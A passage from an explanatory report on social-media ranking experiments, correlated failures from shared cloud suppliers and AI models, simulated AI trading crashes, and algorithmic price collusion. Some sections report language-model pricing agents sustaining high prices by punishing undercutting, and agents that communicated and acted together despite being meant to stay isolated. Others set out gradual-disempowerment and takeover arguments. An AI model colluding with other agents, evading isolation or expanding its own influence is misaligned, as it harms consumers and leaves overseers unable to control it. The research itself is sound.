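Participants in Music Lab could visit only once, could not discuss the songs, and had no personalised ranking. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside the laboratory. Their experiment also produced eight separate histories to compare, whereas everyone on X or YouTube shares one history, so an analyst cannot observe how else it might have gone.

### Experiments on real feeds

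On real platforms, researchers have instead compared different feeds, either between people or for the same person. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from followed accounts. Participants then rated all the posts in mixed order, without being told which feed each came from.

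The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about those opponents after reading the algorithm's posts. When asked which posts they wanted to see, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political posts, time spent, a measure of success that the company could easily collect, therefore moved in the opposite direction to what users said they wanted.

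Changing what people see in their feeds may not change their political views. In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Another experiment in the same project reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources, also without measurably changing their attitudes.

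Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later criticised the 2020 work in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They argued that Meta had changed its algorithm during the test by introducing emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election. If so, the people who kept the algorithmic feed got an unusually cautious version of it, and the comparison cannot show what the normal version did. The criticism does not invalidate the null result, because the two feeds still differed a great deal, but it limits the result to the algorithm Meta ran in those months. Independent researchers face the same risk, since a platform can change its ranking at any time without telling them.

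In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to alter X's feed without X's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a server. There, a language model scored the political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four.

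After three days without changes, the extension re-ranked some participants' feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 points in the first group and fell by 2.5 in the second. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Most participants noticed no effect on their feeds, and the number of reposts and likes did not change significantly.

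These estimates are uncertain. The likely range for the first runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the treatment was much more specific than Meta's, because the extension targeted hostile posts directly, while a chronological feed removes some and adds others.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a further reason for the null result. Studies at Meta had switched the algorithm off for people who were already using it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment also showed the effect of switching the algorithm on.

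Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction:

| Opinion | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it did not significantly change either opinion. Switching it on or off did not change party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

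The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, and those who left it kept the accounts they had already followed, so their chronological feed still reflected some of the algorithm's earlier influence. This resembles a metastable failure, which outlasts its trigger, although the follows and opinions that persist here may or may not count as damage.

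The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Of the users who began on the chronological feed, only 556 let the researchers examine the accounts they followed. In that group, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people. The researchers also did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but this adjustment cannot rule out differences in personality.

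### What short experiments on individuals miss

The experiments that altered people's feeds did so for only a tiny share of each platform's users, so creators had no reason to notice. If 5,000 of a platform's 100 million users take part in an experiment, a creator with 100,000 followers will have about five participants among them. The creator will keep writing for the other 99,995, and participants in every group will see those posts.

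Suppose ranking by engagement raises the share of angry posts in a feed by 2 percentage points, because it picks the angriest available posts. Suppose also that creators see angry posts succeed and write more of them, which adds 5 points to every feed, including chronological ones. An experiment comparing the two kinds of feed would find a difference of 2 points. If the platform stopped ranking any feeds by engagement, and creators went back to their old habits, the share of angry posts in those feeds would eventually fall by 7 points.

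These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the second effect on a large platform. It could also work in the opposite direction. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, as the browser extension did for a few hundred people, creators might learn to express the same hostility in words the language model did not flag. The benefit would then be smaller than in the experiment.

Milli and colleagues note this limitation in their own comparison. Their baseline, a chronological feed, contained posts from people who had learned what the algorithm rewards and from accounts that users had discovered through it. If the algorithm had made those posts angrier too, the gap of 0.47 standard deviations would understate its total effect. On the other hand, they measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade within hours.

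Longer experiments would catch some of this, such as changes in whom people follow. To capture how creators respond, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole community and compare it with other communities, as Music Lab did with its worlds. This takes many participants, because each community counts as a single observation. Music Lab needed more than 5,000 people in each run to get eight observations. On a real platform the communities would also overlap, since people follow accounts in other countries and repost what they find there.

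### How much users choose for themselves

Many researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. If viewers look for this material themselves, changing the algorithm will do little to keep them from it.

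The feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison between the two influences. They measured what share of the political posts in each feed was conservative:

| Users | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The two groups' chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, differ by 47 percentage points. The algorithm moved each group's share by less than 4 points. On this measure, whom people follow matters far more than how X ranks the posts.

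However, about three quarters of these users had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, so some of their follows probably began as recommendations. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The ranking itself added about 3 points to the share of conservative posts. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the first comes from a small sample, but they suggest that the algorithm may have had more effect through the follows it encouraged than through the order of posts on any one day.

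Ranking posts by what users say they want has mixed results too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts that each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, but most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping posts by the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so users said they were happy to see at least some of that feed's hostility.

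Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, probably because people often reply to things that annoy them. Users chose to reply, but they weren't asking to see more posts like these by doing so.

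The YouTube studies similarly leave open how much recommendations influence what people watch. They count a subscription as the viewer's own choice, even if the viewer first found the channel through a recommendation months earlier. A link from another site is harder to attribute to YouTube, but the viewer may have found it in another platform's feed.

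## How shared software and AI models make separate systems fail together

Systems that never affect one another can still fail together if they share a part, a supplier, a model or a source of information. This is called correlated failure.

### The arithmetic of a shared part

If ten banks' payment systems each failed on 1 day in 100, and the failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing on a given day would be (1/100)¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If every failure came from one part that all ten relied on, they would all fail together on 1 day in 100, or three or four times a year.

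Both cases average one bank failure every ten days, so a manager who looks only at one bank's record can't tell which arrangement the bank is in. Independent banks even have more days when at least one bank fails, about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. But a customer with accounts at two banks would notice the difference, because the second account is useful only if it works when the first one doesn't.

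Even a little sharing makes joint failures much more common. If a tenth of each bank's failures come from the shared part, all ten banks fail together on about 1 day in 1,000, or about once every three years. The other failures add almost nothing to that figure.

### Dependencies that customers did not choose

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world crashed at the same time. They all ran security software from CrowdStrike, which had just sent out an update. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20 to the component that processed it. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) explains that trying to read the missing input caused a memory error that crashed the computer. TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026* puts the number of crashed devices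 at about 8.5 million and the cost to the largest US companies at an estimated $5.4 billion. An ordinary programming mistake did this much damage because so many organisations received the same update.

Those organisations had chosen CrowdStrike, but in a cloud outage people can lose a service because of a supplier they have never heard of. On 20 October 2026, a power problem at a Google data centre in London disrupted 38 of its cloud services. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists banking apps, court video links and delivery services among those affected. The financial company Revolut had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe, and probably few of its customers in other countries knew that their cards depended on one site in London. The AWS outage of October 2025 also interrupted Netflix, Snapchat and many online shops.

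A backup can depend on the same supplier as the system it is meant to replace. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 also disrupted the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft's services. Philip Ma, an investor, told Khaleej Times that buying another application gives little protection if it runs on the same unavailable systems.

CityNews counts four large outages in the four weeks to 16 November 2026 and concludes that they were probably unrelated. Within each outage, the systems that failed together belonged to customers of the same supplier.

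The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, have surveyed firms about their AI suppliers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The equivalent figures in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were 73% and 44%. Part of the rise may come from changes in the group of firms and the scope of the questions, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. Firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

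### When both firms adopt the better algorithm

Firms and other decision-makers can also rely on the same algorithm, which is called algorithmic monoculture. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make the algorithm fail everywhere at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when no such event occurs and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

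In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff to rank the candidates, or buy a ranking from a vendor that gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

In a simplified version of the problem, with invented numbers, the pool contains one outstanding candidate. Each firm's staff recognise this person 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Any ranking that misses this person puts them last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring them.

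| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when both relied on staff. The firm that chooses second now repeats the first firm's mistake because they share a list, whereas independent staff might find the person the first firm missed.

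Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would do better without it. The theorem holds under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must on average be better than the second choice on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

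The trap exists only when the algorithm's accuracy falls within a limited range. In the example, an algorithm that recognised the outstanding candidate more than 75% of the time would leave both firms better off than relying on their staff. The loss is also small, since one of the firms hires this candidate 70% of the time instead of 75%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open whether the same is true in several other models of monoculture.

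### How alike language models are

Firms that buy AI models from different companies may still get the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that more than 350 models gave to the same questions. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

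Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they had different makers and designs. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three vendors may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than those of mediocre models.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that any measurement of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. But if a question contains an obvious trap, students who have never met will make the same mistake, so some of the agreement between models may come from the questions. This matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to a firm that wants a second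 model to catch the first one's errors, because the second model will miss a shared error whatever its cause.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much independence is lost when agents run on the same model. The correlation between such agents' errors was about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that ten correlated ones are worth gives

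10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

A market of ten such agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margin of error is about five points, so the market may not have been worse, but using ten agents showed no clear benefit.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches that any careful recruiter would reject, so the gap does not measure error alone.

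### A fake headline and 400 trading agents

Shared errors are more dangerous when they also feed back on one another. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models trade, then put agents that trade the same way into a simulated market.

GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash were each given a series of market snapshots. In each snapshot, the model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Some snapshots included an unsourced headline saying that the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

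Without a headline, the models differed. Luna did not trade on price changes. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

The models also sold on real hoaxes, including the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Tests on famous events can be misleading, as the models' responses to a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 show. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. After Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Luna nearly always held, usually citing the lack of confirmation.

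The simulated market traded one stock, with a true value of $100 a share, for an hour. Ordinary investors bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Each AI agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, the time a popular open-source trading agent took to decide. An agent that sold used a single order. Wang and Saxena ran the simulation 50 times for each setting and counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

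The table shows the average deepest fall for three shocks, first without agents and then with 400 agents that all follow the same model.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Someone sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Someone sells 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

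The fake headline caused a flash crash in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they followed. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in only 2% of runs with 100 agents but in 92% of runs with 200. The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares, the same number as the seller in the second row. That seller sold 200 shares a second for ten minutes, and the investors could buy at that rate once the price was about $2.50 below its true value. The agents sold within about four minutes, and each sale moved the price more as the market became more volatile.

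The last row shows a shock about as large as the 2010 Flash Crash, with no attacker and no false information. DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the fall, from 9.2% to 17.3%, because they sold as prices fell, while Luna agents added nothing to it because they ignored prices. The main result therefore applies to all three models, but the near-doubling is specific to DeepSeek.

How far this carries over to real markets depends on the assumptions, and Wang and Saxena varied many of them:

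- **One order per sale.** When agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did in every run.
- **Similar timing.** When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, and 600 did in 97%. Real agents do not share a clock, so this is probably the more realistic setting.
- **A thinly traded share.** In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the accounts run by AI agents that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same share and decide as one model does.

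The assumption most likely to mislead is how ordinary investors behave. In the simulation, they know the share's true value and keep buying as it falls. In 2010 many buyers withdrew, and a similar withdrawal would make a real crash worse than the simulated one. On the other hand, real companies deny false reports, and professional traders who recognise a hoax can buy within seconds, which could make a real crash milder. The simulation shows that a few hundred similar agents can crash a thin market, but not how likely they are to do so.

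Wang and Saxena also tried several safeguards. When a rule outside the model froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall, the average drop after the headline shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The trading pause that US exchanges use never started in 300 headline runs, because the price fell so gradually that the average it is compared with fell too. Automatic stop-losses were worse than no safeguard, because they triggered one another and turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than half.

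### Warnings from central banks

Central banks had described this mechanism before the simulation. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, returned to the subject in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026. She said that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and that authorities should consider safeguards that could halt trading across a whole market. She also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

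By November the Bank of England was more worried about common suppliers. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". It also points to recent incidents that showed how hard groups of agents are to control. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks agents could drain deposits or investments quickly even if each one does what its owner intended. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that amplify operational risk.

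These warnings are mostly about what agents may do later. In the 2026 survey of British firms, 80% of those that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% were letting agents make high-impact decisions, such as executing trades, or planned to. The survey does not cover private investors who connect an agent to a brokerage account, the group that Wang and Saxena simulated.

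The Bank of England is running its own simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding. A parliamentary committee had accused it of waiting to see what happened. The Bank denied this, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

### When variety is worth its cost

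The best argument for large shared suppliers is that they are more reliable, because a cloud company can afford specialist engineers and spare data centres that a small bank can't. Running everything in-house doesn't prevent outages. According to Realtid's *FI*, Sweden's financial regulator found that 48.7% of the serious IT incidents that firms reported between April 2025 and October 2026 involved outside IT suppliers, so slightly more than half did not. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) puts the supplier share of cyber incidents at euro area banks at about one in five.

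Suppose the ten banks can replace their own systems, which each fail on 1 day in 100, with a shared one that fails on 1 day in 500. Each bank would then have a fifth as many outages. If ten banks failing together do ten times the harm of one failing alone, the move is clearly right.

But the harm may grow faster than that, because customers of a failed bank can use another bank only if one is working. If the harm grows with the square of the number of banks that are down, ten failing together do 100 times the harm of one. The average daily harm is then about 0.11 units with independent systems and 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 with the shared one. The shared system would have to fail on fewer than about 1 day in 920 to be better. The square is an invented rule, but the comparison shows why a bank and its regulator can disagree without either being wrong, since the bank counts its own outages and the regulator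 has to count the days when nobody can pay.

Variety in software and AI models therefore matters most where systems are meant to back each other up, as with payments, hospitals and emergency communications. It matters less for a small shop's website, where an outage shared with other sites is tolerable.

Firms can also easily pay for variety without getting it. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank said the Microsoft and Google outages showed that financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. Adding a second provider means managing contracts, training staff and keeping data consistent, and it helps only if the switch works during an outage. Switching can also cause problems, as the automatic move of Teams traffic did in Microsoft's outage.

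Using different AI models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. In the hiring example, if each firm had its own algorithm with 70% accuracy and independent errors, at least one firm would hire the outstanding candidate 91% of the time, compared with 70% for the shared algorithm. But models with independent errors are hard to obtain, since Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate language models are the most alike.

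Wang and Saxena's results suggest testing how models respond to particular events instead of counting vendors. When they divided 400 agents among the three models, the 2010-sized shock caused a fall of 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because the Luna agents did not sell. The fake headline still crashed the market in every run because all three models sold on it. They also gave agents running on the same model five different investing styles. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this cut the share of fake-headline runs that crashed from 92% to 4%, but with 400 agents every run still crashed. One style followed the market's momentum, so some Luna agents now sold when prices fell, which deepened the fall after the 2010-sized shock from 9.2% to 12.7%.

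## Networks of AI agents and the argument for catastrophic failure

Wang and Saxena's simulated trading agents followed fixed rules for reacting to prices. Other programs adjust their behaviour based on their results. When several of them share a market, each one's results depend on what the others do, so they adapt to one another and can settle into a pattern that nobody chose. Economists have studied this most closely in programs that set prices.

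### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. Cartels use secret agreements to discourage undercutting. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would keep prices high without such an agreement.

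Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would hold the price at about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm left its pricing to a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of estimated profits for each price in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry for the price it had just charged. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. The programs could not exchange messages and were given no information about the market.

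Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a single owner would earn. The programs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This response, which economists call a punishment, made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

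In the simulation, a firm that cuts its price soon loses more than it gains. Under the demand formula, with 100 potential customers and both programs charging 1.78, a level they often settled on, each firm earns 32.3 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 35.5 in that period, a gain of 3.2. In the next period both programs charge about 1.54 and the firm earns only 25.0, which is 7.3 less than before the cut. Prices then take several more periods to recover.

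Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that punishment kept the other programs' prices up. Adding firms weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit measure fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers could look up what every program would do in every situation, which no auditor of a real market can do, but they still could not have found the high price by inspecting one program. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20% before climbing again, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular partner.

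### Whether the learning conditions are realistic

At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change a minute, that would take about 19 months. Profits began to rise much earlier, but a real firm would lose money while its program tried out random prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) objects that most studies ignore the cost of this phase. It also objects that they give all the competing programs the same settings, which it calls "highly unrealistic". But its own results suggest that differences between firms' pricing technology can increase collusion.

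The outcome also depends on the learning rule. Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so it can go a long time without retrying a lower price that once did badly. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes research that traced the high prices to this feature and proved that they disappear if the programs update their estimates for all prices at once. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), reports that some Q-learning results do not hold when random noise is added. But when Calvano and colleagues varied demand at random, the profit measure fell only to between 70% and 80%.

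### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public authority, so economists could look for the same effect in a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from how often a station changed its price, how quickly it followed rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in mid-2017, when the software became widely available, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023).

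Stations that buy software may also have better managers, who could raise profits without it. To allow for this, the researchers used only the part of adoption they could predict from how many of a brand's stations had adopted. They found that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station had adopted, but did not rise if only some had.

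In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the pricing programs. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices. Both findings fit the idea that the programs learned to punish undercutting.

But the researchers never saw the software. Several stations may have bought it from one supplier, whose program could then coordinate their prices using data from all of them. A year is also too short for the kind of learning that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Even a station that changed its price every ten minutes would make only about 53,000 changes in a year. If the programs did learn to collude, they must have learned faster than Q-learning does or trained before the stations used them.

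### Language models as price setters

The objection about time mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they are trained before they are deployed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used nearly the same market as Calvano and colleagues but had GPT-4 set both firms' prices for 300 periods. Each agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI model.

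The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated the profit goal, while the other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the repeated profit goal, and the firms together then earned close to what a single owner would.

A few of the agents' notes contained warnings against price wars, and most of these came from agents with the repeated profit goal. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted each run from an early point after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Later experiments with the newer GPT-5.2 also produced prices above the competitive level.

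Both agents in those runs used the same model with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents, using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two, both maximising long-run profit | 22% |
| Two, one of them maximising short-run profit | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
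| Two, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three, all maximising long-run profit | 36% |
| Four, all maximising long-run profit | 11% |
| Five, all maximising long-run profit | 3% |

Differences in goals or data made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. A regulator who relied on such differences to keep prices down would therefore need to know which kind a market has.

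How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms selling identical products, where competition should push the price almost down to cost. Most of the older learning programs they tested reached that level. Language model agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. But when agents received a summary and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods, their prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine these deployment choices as well as the model and its instructions.

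All these markets are small and simplified, and most have only two sellers. They show that high prices can arise without an agreement, but not how common this is among real firms.

### Other ways groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, distinguishes three types of failure: collusion, miscoordination and conflict. In collusion, agents cooperate although people want them to compete. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. For example, two self-driving cars that meet on a narrow road share the goal of avoiding a crash but will collide if one moves to its left and the other to its right. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two firms' agents exhaust a resource that both firms need.

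The survey lists seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** agents hold private information, which can cause misunderstandings or allow deception.
- **Network effects:** a small change in a few agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training and competition favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
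- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit everyone.
- **Emergent agency:** a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers can use many agents at once, or spread an attack from one agent to the next.

Errors can also compound. If ten agents work in sequence and each gets its step right 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and nobody corrects them. With 50 agents, the success rate falls to about 36%. Adding agents to check the work helps less if they make the same mistakes as the agents they check, as similar language models tend to.

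Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers still tested AI systems in isolation, and that researchers had neglected these risks partly because groups of advanced agents were rare. Their taxonomy lists failures to look for but does not estimate how often each occurs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents communicated and acted together in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

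### The argument for catastrophe

Some researchers argue that networks of AI systems could do permanent harm to humanity even if no system malfunctions or tries to seize power. Their argument has four premises:

1. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems.
2. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it.
3. People gradually lose the knowledge and the power they would need to reverse the process.
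4. A sudden shock, or a slow drift away from what people want, then does lasting harm.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an early version of this argument, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) quote its main points in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Christiano expected machine learning to make society better at getting "what we can measure", which may differ from what people want. For example, a health service might use its systems to shorten waiting lists, and the lists might shrink because fewer patients manage to join them. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, which might end in sudden breakdowns.

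In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a "production web", a scenario in which companies automate their own work and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster. Eventually they supply one another and need neither human workers nor human customers, so they have no business reason to protect people. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it requires high confidence in each premise behind it. If the outcome depends on four premises, each would need a probability of about 84%, given the ones before it, for the total to reach 50%.

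Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without them. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues expect other governments to become more like this.

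### Would competition force people to give up control?

Firms and governments have good reasons to keep control of their AI systems. A firm pays for its own program's mistakes, as Knight Capital's ruin showed, and few governments want an army they can't command. Very few of the British financial firms surveyed in 2026 had given an AI agent broad autonomy.

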